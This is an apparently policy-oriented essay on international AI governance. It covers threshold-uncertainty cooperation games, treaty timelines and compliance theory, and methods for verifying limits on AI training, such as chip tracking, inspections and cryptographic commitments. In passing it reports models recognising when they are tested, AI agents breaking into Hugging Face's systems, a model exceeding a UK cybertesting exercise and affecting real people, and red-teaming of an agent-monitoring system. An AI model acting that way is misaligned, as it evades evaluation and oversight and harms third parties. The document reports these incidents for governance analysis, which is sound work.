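Climate researchers have studied some of these doubts with games in which a group must raise enough money to protect all its members from a loss. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment.

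At 90%, five of the ten groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. At 50%, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10% none did.

A student who paid a fair share gave up €20 and kept €20. A student who paid nothing, in a group that failed, could expect to keep €4 on average when the risk of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Paying therefore made no financial sense at 10%. At 90% the students had a coordination problem, and half the groups still failed to solve it.

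Milinski's students knew both the odds and the target. In a 2012 experiment, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg withheld this information one piece at a time. Cooperation held up when players did not know how large the loss would be, but collapsed when they did not know how much they had to contribute to avoid it. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they looked for the point at which cooperation collapses.

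They recruited 500 students, with ten groups of ten in each of five treatments. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Players first announced non-binding pledges and then made a single decision. With the threshold at 150 chips, if each member bought 15, everyone would end up with €32.50, including €20 that they could not spend in the game. If nobody bought any, everyone would end up with €16.

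The average threshold was the same in every treatment, and only the range around it changed:

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that averted the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
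| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The theory predicted the break between the second and third rows. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 but forgoes the €0.05 it would have earned, a net gain of €0.95. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the group is on course to buy 150, the missing chip costs the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155 and the group is on course for the safe total of 155, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That costs the player €1.50 on average, so buying the chip is still better. With a range of 140 to 160, the average cost drops to €0.75, which is less than the gain. The player then does better to withhold the chip, and the coordination problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

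Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If the damage could be anything from €10 to €20, a player whose withheld chip pushes the group over a known threshold still loses €15 on average. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is known, the fear of crossing it enforces the agreement. When the threshold is uncertain, each player's contribution only slightly changes the odds of crossing it, and players are again tempted to leave the rest to others.

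Milinski's results show that the size of the expected loss still matters. It also determines how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the widest range of uncertainty at which cooperation is stable equals the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, which is 15/0.95, or about 16 chips. By the same formula, a loss of €95 would make cooperation stable even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. This may help to explain why people who fear human extinction from AI find the case for restraint obvious despite the uncertainty, while people who expect serious but limited accidents do not.

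*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later experiment on whether early warnings help groups cooperate, notes that groups in previous games cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold, though often too little to stay safe. Players did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the probability of each possible value. AI looks most like this last case, because nobody has a credible probability distribution for the level of capability at which control fails.

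### From students to states

The games provide good evidence about incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg changed one feature at a time, and behaviour shifted roughly where their theory predicted. Each treatment had only ten groups, but the difference between the two narrowest ranges and the three wider ones is far too large to be due to chance.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about what states would do. A student decides alone, for a few euros, and never meets the other players again, whereas a head of government answers to voters, companies and the armed forces and deals with the same rivals for years. States can also inspect, pay and punish each other, which the students could not. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer, which used trade restrictions to make staying outside costly. They see such penalties as the remedy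 when fear of the threshold is too weak to keep a group cooperating.

In other respects the games are easier than the AI problem. No student won a prize for causing the group's catastrophe, while a government may believe that the most dangerous AI system is also the most valuable one to own. Generous students could make up for a stingy one, but if a single developer can build a system that nobody controls, restraint by all the others won't make up for it. Every student also read the same instructions and answered control questions about them, so the experiments did not test what happens when people doubt that others see the danger as they do.

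### Governments that change their minds

Leicht thinks governments are far from such a common understanding. His main evidence is the "diffusion framework", an American plan from the end of the Biden administration that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and divided EU members between tiers. Leicht argues that if governments had understood what AI would mean for their economies and security, they would have fought hard over their places, and he saw little sign of it. This evidence is at most suggestive, because governments often complain in private and the Trump administration dropped the plan within months, before there was much time to bargain.

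His argument about time is stronger. Each time a government starts to take AI more seriously, it changes its mind about which risks are real and which benefits it must not miss. Talks that begin with deepfakes, copyright or jobs may move on to weapons and strategic advantage, and by then the early compromises no longer match what anyone wants.

Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the draft regulated AI mainly by use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral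 AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both young companies that hoped to compete with American companies.

This fits Leicht's account in several ways. A product safety law had become a dispute about industrial policy, and national leaders had taken an interest in legislation that specialists used to handle. But the negotiators reached a deal within weeks. The final Act requires documentation from developers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones, and adds risk assessment, testing and incident reporting for the most capable models. Chatham House stresses that France and Germany succeeded in weakening these rules. The rules are weaker than in the Parliament's version, but the Act is stricter on frontier models than the 2021 proposal, because growing attention to AI had led to the new duties as well as the late revolt against them.

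The revolt is also poor evidence of a disagreement about danger. Chatham House attributes it to concerns about competitiveness, so the governments involved may have changed their view of how regulation would affect their economies more than their view of the risk. The EU also had a fixed legislative procedure, no single government with a veto, and parliamentary elections in June 2024 that gave everyone a reason to finish. A global treaty would lack these advantages. The same dispute could have ended the EU talks if France and Germany had been able to leave them, as the United States and China can leave treaty talks.

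Governments have continued to revise their views of the danger. Over the past decade, according to Lawfare, the G7's statements on AI went from enthusiasm to concern about safety and back to a focus on prosperity. The American government has moved the other way on at least one issue. In February, Kratsios rejected global governance in New Delhi, but by July the government was asking companies to restrict releases at home, so a negotiator who had planned around its earlier position would have had to start again. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed. Officials had already asked Anthropic to limit access to two models because of what they could do in cyberattacks.

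### Treaties and the speed of AI

How much a government's views can shift during a negotiation depends on how long the negotiation lasts. Treaties vary a lot:

| Treaty | Formal negotiations | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965–1968 | 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980–1992 | 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986–September 1987 | January 1989 |
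| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2022–2024 | Not in force |

For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the longest software tasks that AI agents can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human professional. That length had doubled about every seven months for six years. At this pace, AI agents could handle tasks about eleven times as long by the end of a two-year negotiation, and more than twice as long after nine months, the length of the Montreal talks.

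AI agents have improved faster than the trend in the report suggested. The report drew on evidence from before December 2025, when agents managed tasks of about half an hour and the trend pointed to tasks lasting days by 2030. By December 2026, leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Some forecasters expect the gap to widen sharply. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, which now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI speeds up AI research and so its own improvement. If governments began negotiating a treaty in December 2026 and moved as fast as they did on the Montreal Protocol, they would agree on a text in September 2027 and the treaty would take effect in early 2029. If the forecast is right, that would be after the intelligence explosion had begun.

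Governments can move faster when they want to. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks in July 1963, and it took effect that October. But their governments had been discussing limits on nuclear tests since the 1950s and had already worked out much of the substance. States can also start to follow an agreement before it enters into force, so the last column of the table overstates the delay.

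Governments that disagree about the danger could also promise to restrain their developers only if models reach a stated capability. A government that thinks this will never happen gives up very little, by its own estimate, while a more worried one gets the protection it wants. Leicht considers such conditional commitments nearly impossible to negotiate in advance. His argument suggests that as models approach the stated capability, the government that expected to give up very little will realize how much it has to give up, and may try to change the agreement.

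### What a shared scientific assessment can settle

Parties with different expectations can sometimes accept the same terms if a deal is conditional, so Chatham House's claim that international agreements "cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk" seems too strong. Still, a common body of evidence should help, and the *International AI Safety Report* is the most developed attempt to provide one. The governments at Bletchley Park asked for it in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the second edition, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

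Twenty-nine countries, including China, India and the United Kingdom, nominated members of the report's advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States, which had backed the first edition, did not, but American researchers helped write the report, and reviewers came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Nominating an expert commits a government to little, because the panel gave only technical feedback and the report neither recommends policies nor represents the views of the governments that supported it.

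Bengio and colleagues found broad agreement about what AI could do and what harms had already happened. Capabilities were improving quickly but unevenly, criminals were using AI for fraud and cyberattacks, and safeguards were getting better but still failed. The contributors also agreed that testing before release had become less reliable because models increasingly recognised when they were being tested.

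They left much larger questions open:

- **Loss of control.** Some experts consider it implausible that AI could escape human control in a way that would be very costly or impossible to reverse. Others think the outcome could be as bad as human extinction.
- **Jobs.** Some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, and others expect large falls in employment and wages.
- **Cyberattacks.** It remains uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.
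- **Progress to 2030.** The OECD's four scenarios run from a standstill to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, and the report treats all of them as plausible.

In a pilot study that the report cites, the median AI forecasting expert gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of past progress in two years. "Superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. Even specialists in forecasting therefore differed by more than a factor of two on the likelihood of the development that would leave diplomats the least time.

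The climate experiments suggest that the report would help most by reducing uncertainty about where the threshold lies, but it mostly reduces uncertainty about present harms. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, even with full access to their own systems, they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. If models also learn to behave differently under testing, the range of possible thresholds could widen even as the science improves. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, narrowing the range from 100–200 to 140–160 did not help any group avoid catastrophe, so modest scientific progress may change little in negotiations until it passes some point that nobody can identify beforehand.

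The report does more to reduce governments' doubts about what other governments believe. The Chinese and British governments each know that the other has seen the same findings and sent an expert to comment on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists research priorities shared by a group whose steering committee includes prominent scientists from the United States and China. But agreement among scientists is only weak evidence of what their governments believe. Because of the United States' absence from the main report, the doubt remains greatest between the United States and China, the two powers that matter most.

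Any such assessment also goes out of date quickly. The report's organisers introduced shorter updates between editions because the field was moving "too quickly for a single annual Report" (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. They named three conditions for it: sufficient capability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and an environment that allows it. In September the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, found that all three were present together that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

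The two findings disagree less than they appear to, because they define loss of control differently. In the February report, the term covers only situations in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, while the panel counted any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. People did stop the agents, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. Still, a government relying on the February report to judge how near the danger was would have needed a new assessment seven months later, which is less time than it took to negotiate the Montreal Protocol.

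## What compliance means and how it can be checked

Governments that agree on a danger and how to respond to it still have to find out whether the others are complying. In a coordination problem, they need this information to keep trusting each other, and if their interests conflict, they also need it to ensure that no government gains by cheating.

### Keeping a promise and achieving its aim

Compliance is conduct that matches what an instrument requires. Implementation is putting the instrument into practice at home, for example by passing laws and setting up agencies. Effectiveness is how far the instrument achieves its aim. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) measures effectiveness by how much a rule changes behaviour in the desired direction, because too many other things affect whether the underlying problem improves.

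Compliance with a treaty can be high even when the treaty has almost no effect. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, the quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Whalers appeared to keep within them, but the whale population still crashed. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures, so actual compliance was lower than it had seemed. After 1991, former Soviet states complied perfectly with many pollution treaties because their economies had collapsed.

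A rule can also work when people don't fully comply with it. In the late 1980s Los Angeles could exceed the American limit for ozone on 180 days a year. By 1999 the estimate was under 60 days. The city was still violating the Clean Air Act, but the law had probably helped to reduce its pollution.

Many AI commitments are closer to the whaling quotas. For example, a developer can keep its Seoul promise to publish a risk threshold by choosing one so high that none of its models will reach it. Precise rules can fail too. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that inspectors might prove that a developer stayed under a limit on the computation used to train a model, without learning whether the limit makes anyone safer. As algorithms improve, developers could build dangerous models while staying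 under it.

### Why states break agreements

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states generally intend to keep their treaties. Following an agreed rule saves a government from recalculating its interests every time, and the treaty already reflects those interests to some extent because the government helped negotiate it. Officials also feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can prove either this assumption or the rival one, that states break treaties whenever it benefits them. They prefer theirs because it is more useful to people trying to improve compliance.

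"On Compliance" (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) traces most violations to unclear texts, lack of capacity and delay. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars "along the periphery" of their territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. The next Soviet radar, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, was about 700 kilometres from the border, and some observers thought the earlier lack of reaction had encouraged the Soviet Union to build it there.

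Lack of capacity was the main obstacle to compliance with the Montreal Protocol. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Rich countries fail as well. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany, although both countries had export controls. Laws and industries also take years to change, so a state that is partway to compliance may look non-compliant.

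On this view, clearer rules, technical and financial help, openness and discussion do more good than sanctions, which are expensive and hard to organise. Chayes and Chayes add that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk plainly violated the missile treaty, but the treaty stayed in force through years of argument, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

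Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states choose which treaties to make, and mostly choose ones they can easily keep. They imagine a school board member who finds that her district's orchestras rehearse 75% less than those of a better-funded district but make no more mistakes, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music.

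Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties usually create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need heavier punishment. In their model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

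Their best historical example is the naval treaty of 1922, which set limits on warships. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. This happened even though the tonnage limits were clear and both countries were rich, competent naval powers.

From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Regulators then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Ports could detain a tanker without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues attribute the compliance to this penalty, but the new rule also made violations much easier to see, and we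 can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

Evidence from a wide range of treaties also supports enforcement. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises Poirier and Hoffman's review of 224 quantitative studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. In other areas, such as security and the environment, enforcement was the only design choice they could link to better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

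This result is weaker evidence against inspecting AI data centres than it seems, because "oversight" covers very different things. As Dai points out, inspectors visit sites under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while most human-rights treaties have no comparable system. States that accept sanctions may also have been more willing to change in the first place. Still, the finding suggests that information about violations achieves little if nobody acts on it.

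### What the two theories predict for AI

If Chayes and Chayes are right, most violations of an AI agreement will be unintentional. Governments will read terms such as "frontier model" and "adequate safeguards" differently, and take years to write the necessary rules. Many won't know what their own companies are doing. A government can comply with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing, but an AI agreement would require it to control private companies, as pollution treaties do. Helping governments draft laws and test models would then do more for compliance than threatening them.

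Downs and colleagues' argument implies that states will mostly comply with current AI instruments because these require so little. That compliance would be almost no evidence of whether states would obey a limit on the speed of development, which would require much more of them.

Each theory fits one version of the two-state example. In the coordination problem, a state gains nothing by cheating on a partner who complies, so a violation is probably a mistake, and punishing it could destroy the trust the agreement depends on. In the prisoner's dilemma, technical help cannot remove the temptation to cheat. Limits on frontier development resemble the prisoner's dilemma, so Downs and colleagues are more convincing about them. Most of what governments have negotiated so far is closer to the coordination problem, where Chayes and Chayes are more convincing.

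Even small violations are also harder to tolerate with frontier AI. The United States could safely argue about the Krasnoyarsk radar for years because one radar did not upset the nuclear balance. A single secret training run, however, might produce the system that an agreement was meant to prevent.

### How good detection has to be

Suppose that two states agree to restrain their developers and that each can check on the other. If both comply, each gets 4. If one cheats, the other catches it with probability *d* and starts racing too, which leaves both with 2. If the cheating goes unnoticed, the cheater races alone and gets 5. A state that cheats on a complying partner therefore gets 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* on average, or 5 − 3*d*. This is less than it would get by complying if *d* exceeds 1/3.

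Inspectors therefore don't need to catch everything. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by telling senators that no verification is perfect but that several layers of it would be enough.

Trust still matters, because detection only turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. A state that complies while its partner cheats gets a payoff of 2 if it detects the cheating and 0 if it doesn't. When *d* is 50%, a state should comply only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its partner will, as in the original coordination problem. When *d* is 80%, it needs to be only about 22% sure.

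The required chance of detection rises with the temptation. If racing alone were worth 10, *d* would have to exceed 75%. The one-third figure also depends on several favourable assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | More than 33% |
| The partner responds to only half of the violations it detects | More than 67% |
| Detection comes late, and the cheating state still gets 3.5 | More than 67% |
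| Detection comes so late that the cheating state still gets 4 or more | No chance is high enough |
| False alarms give a complying state a 10% chance of ending up with 2 | More than 40% |
| An extra penalty leaves a state caught cheating with 0 | More than 20% |

Late detection is probably the most serious of these problems for AI. By the time inspectors discover a forbidden model, its developer may have used it to gain a lasting lead, or thieves may have copied it. The model may also have caused a disaster that harmed the complying state. A calculation that treats detection as a return to an ordinary race omits these possibilities.

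States have also failed to respond to violations before. According to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about or suspected.

### What inspectors could observe

The simplest check is to ask governments or companies to report on themselves. In public health, states' own assessments are the main way to monitor compliance with the international rules on preparing for epidemics. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a 2025 article, describes these assessments as open to manipulation and notes that few states use the voluntary outside reviews meant to correct them. The reports the OECD collects from AI companies under the Hiroshima process have the same weakness.

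*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) bases stronger checks on specialised AI chips, as do Baker and colleagues. Chips are physical objects, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They say inspectors must confirm both that declared work follows the rules and that nobody is doing undeclared work, at either a known or a hidden data centre.

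The table gives the main methods and how ready they were in mid-2025.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | How many chips a declared site has, and whether any leave | Hidden sites; what the chips are computing | Usable at once if governments allow access |
| Satellite images and espionage | Large buildings, power supply, signs of hidden sites | Most details of the computing | In use; results uncertain |
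| Security features inside chips | Which models, data and code a chip used | Tampering by a skilled state; flaws planted by the manufacturer | Basic versions common; not secure enough |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Differences between declared and actual work | Hidden sites; cheating that defeats the analysis | Needs development and testing |
| Power meters and repeat runs | Whether declared work accounts for all the chips' time | Data and code made to fool a repeat run | Needs development and trusted computers |
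| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Secrets kept by a few loyal people | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a state could spread its chips over many small sites. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras right away. They might also be able to verify the location of future chips by measuring how quickly the chips respond to servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position.

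Watching from outside is less reliable than inspection. Harack and colleagues note that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no inspections because governments thought that nobody could hide a naval build-up. Japan's undetected violations suggest they were too confident. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but satellite images can't show whether its chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

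To show that it hasn't trained a forbidden model, a data centre's operator could keep a register of everything the centre's chips do. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and check that the results matched. They would then compare the total declared work with the chips' capacity, estimated partly from power use. The site would pass if the chip-hours unaccounted for were too few for a large training run.

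The main gap in this method is distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. One remedy is to group chips, perhaps 128 at a time, and severely limit how much data can pass between groups. Each group could still run a finished model and send out text, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently.

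An agreement might let a company release a model only after it passes a safety test. Inspectors would have to check that the company released the same model it tested. Secure areas inside some chips can help by running only code that both sides have approved. But Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of testing is still immature, and a genuine result is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. This problem is worse with models that can recognise when they are being tested.

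Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: features inside chips, network taps, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Such layers could be useful even if each is weak. In the detection example, four independent methods that each had a 10% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 34% of the time, just above the one-third threshold. But a state planning to cheat would try to defeat all the layers at once, so their failures might not be independent.

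Researchers disagree somewhat about how much verification can rely on people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Baker and colleagues treat them as full layers of verification but call their effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues would use them mainly to support other methods, because people can be unreliable and inspectors pose security risks. Nobody has tried these methods against a state determined to hide a frontier AI project, so caution seems wise.

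### Why states fear inspection

A state that lets inspectors into its data centres may expose model weights, training methods or military work, as well as the size of its lead. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Even states that demand inspections can be reluctant to be inspected themselves. Chayes and Chayes note that when the Soviet Union finally accepted almost unlimited on-site inspection in 1987, the United States backed away from its own demand for it.

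Keeping everything secret doesn't work either. In the 1980s, a legal unit in the US Defense Department reviewed tests of space-based missile defences for compliance with the 1972 missile treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but they were classified, so the Soviet Union could not check them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted the same arrangement from the Soviet Union. AI companies that ask outsiders to trust confidential safety reviews are in a similar position.

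Harack and colleagues suggest a way for a state to prove compliance without handing over its secrets:

1. As a data centre works, its hardware produces a "cryptographic commitment" for each piece of data, a short string that fixes the data's content without revealing it.
2. The state later sends the actual data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together.
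3. Computers there check that the data match the earlier commitments, so the state can't substitute a harmless model for a forbidden one.
4. They run the other side's tests, which can also stay secret.
5. Only the results leave the building.

The commitments could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new equipment attached to the network. Using both would protect the system if one failed.

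Each side would still have to trust the hardware. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a manufacturer could hide a backdoor in it. Simpler equipment outside the chip is easier to inspect, and rivals could manufacture it together. The neutral data centre would be an exceptionally valuable target for spies, and Harack and colleagues list its design among the problems that still need research. Baker and colleagues add that a system without adequate limits could concentrate information and power with whoever runs it.

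Compliance is hardest to check for military AI. Harack and colleagues expect AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of serious work, because armed forces move them around and keep secret how they behave.

### How soon verification could be ready

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could already verify some modest agreements, such as pooling resources for a joint project. States could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They expected new features inside chips to take several years to design and spread. Equipment outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, although its cost and difficulty at scale were unknown. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious about one such device, a secure processor fitted alongside existing chips,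 which they thought engineers could probably design and test in under two years.

If the technology for checking compliance takes five years from July 2025, it will be ready in July 2030, well after the intelligence explosion that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027. Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to give each other more access instead. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology, but inspections would expose more secrets. An agreement in 2027 would therefore probably require more trust between rivals, or more fear of AI, than the same agreement in 2030.

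## The shortage of experts

Compliance with an AI agreement takes skilled work. Someone has to decide what a phrase like "adequate safeguards" means for a particular model, test the model, and notice when a company's report leaves something out. Few governments have many people who can do this, so a shortage of experts is a common explanation for weak compliance. That explanation is right only if the work needs experts, the responsible bodies have too few of them, and hiring more would change how states or companies behave.

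### Tasks that need experts

| Task | What the staff do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing technical rules | Turn general terms into tests, thresholds and reporting forms | Benchmarks for "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act |
| Testing models | Design tests, run them securely, and judge whether the model showed its full ability | The British institute's tests of hacking skills |
| Reading company reports | Find weak arguments and missing evidence | Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which runs to 186 pages |
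| Reporting abroad | Explain findings to other governments and answer their questions | Meetings of the network of AI institutes |
| Inspecting | Compare what a company declares with its chips, records and staff | Data-centre visits, which no AI agreement yet requires |
| Settling disputes | Decide contested technical facts | Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold |

These tasks require people with different skills. In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 posts in its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists ten technical specialisms, including model testing, the security of model weights, AI chips, auditing, and dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Commission also wanted lawyers, paralegals and case managers. According to the OECD,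 the same office represents the Commission at the OECD, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and the network of AI institutes. This international work competes with enforcement for its specialists' time.

Testing can go wrong even at a well-equipped institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute told Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since changed its practice.

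The work is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to speeding up AI research were becoming harder to measure. Their organisation, METR, is an American non-profit that tests frontier models, and it needed eleven contributors for an update on this one area.

Governments can meet many of their current obligations with hardly any experts. They can attend the UN Dialogue or endorse a summit declaration without employing a machine-learning researcher. A shortage of experts therefore can't explain much of the compliance record so far. It would matter far more under an agreement that limited what developers may build.

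### How many people the work would take

Suppose an institute assesses 12 models a year, and each assessment takes three people four weeks. The work takes 12 × 3 × 4 = 144 person-weeks a year. After holidays, training and illness, a full-time employee has perhaps 40 to 44 working weeks a year, so the institute needs between three and four full-time assessors.

These assumptions are close to what outside testers have done. In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That October, METR reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. But both exercises examined only the company's monitoring, which is a small part of what an inspector would need to know about.

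The institute also needs more assessors than its average workload suggests. If three developers finish models in the same month, it needs nine assessors at once. If it wants two people in each of the Commission's ten specialisms, so that work can continue when one leaves, it needs twenty, however few models it tests. Continuous supervision takes even more people. Anthropic has six METR employees working inside the company, and at that rate the five AI developers that signed the White House accord would need a total of 30.

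Even 30 is a small number for a government. The most urgent need is probably for a few hundred people worldwide with rare skills, most of whom could earn more at the companies they would be checking.

### Staff at the public bodies

The EU has published the most about its staff. In May 2024 the Commission said the AI Office would have more than 140 employees when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A later Commission page listed more than 125. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* then reported that the Office had passed 140, with over 40 people in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. The Office therefore seems to have reached its announced size much later than planned.

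Many of those 140 do other work, such as promoting research and innovation. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the two units responsible for compliance and for the most advanced models had a combined 71 people when the EU began to enforce new parts of the AI Act in August 2026. The 40 new posts would increase that number by more than half, but they depend on the 2027 budget, and the contracts start at one year and can't exceed six. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counted well over 100 responsibilities for the Office and found that it had hired 27 "technology specialists" in two early rounds of recruitment.

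National authorities in the EU may be worse off. They oversee many uses of AI that the Office does not, such as in hiring or credit. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped write parts of the Act, said in May 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical staff to companies that paid far more. Authorities needed real experts just "to understand what companies are telling them", he said in Riley (2025), *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*. He expected them to need at least two to three years to build up capacity, or until 2027 or 2028. This is one insider's judgement, but he had little reason to exaggerate the weakness of a law he had worked on.

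Britain's institute started with more money than its American counterpart. It grew out of a task force that received £100 million in 2023, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. By 2025, the British institute had more than 100 technical staff. The UN has a scientific panel to assess evidence, but no comparable testing body.

The shortage of experts is hardest on small delegations. A small country's mission to the UN may have only a handful of diplomats to cover every subject on the agenda, and in July 2026 the meetings in Geneva and Shanghai were less than two weeks apart. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the diplomats who would have to negotiate AI agreements remain largely unaware of AI's implications, even apart from differences in wealth.

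Most poorer states could easily comply with a limit on developing frontier models, even with few AI experts, because nobody in those countries is building one. The shortage would mainly leave them unable to judge whether the United States, China and the companies were complying. A government that cannot judge this has to accept someone else's assessment or stay out of the agreement. If the agreement also required it to stop chip smuggling, it would need customs officers more than AI researchers.

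### Shortages that hiring would not fix

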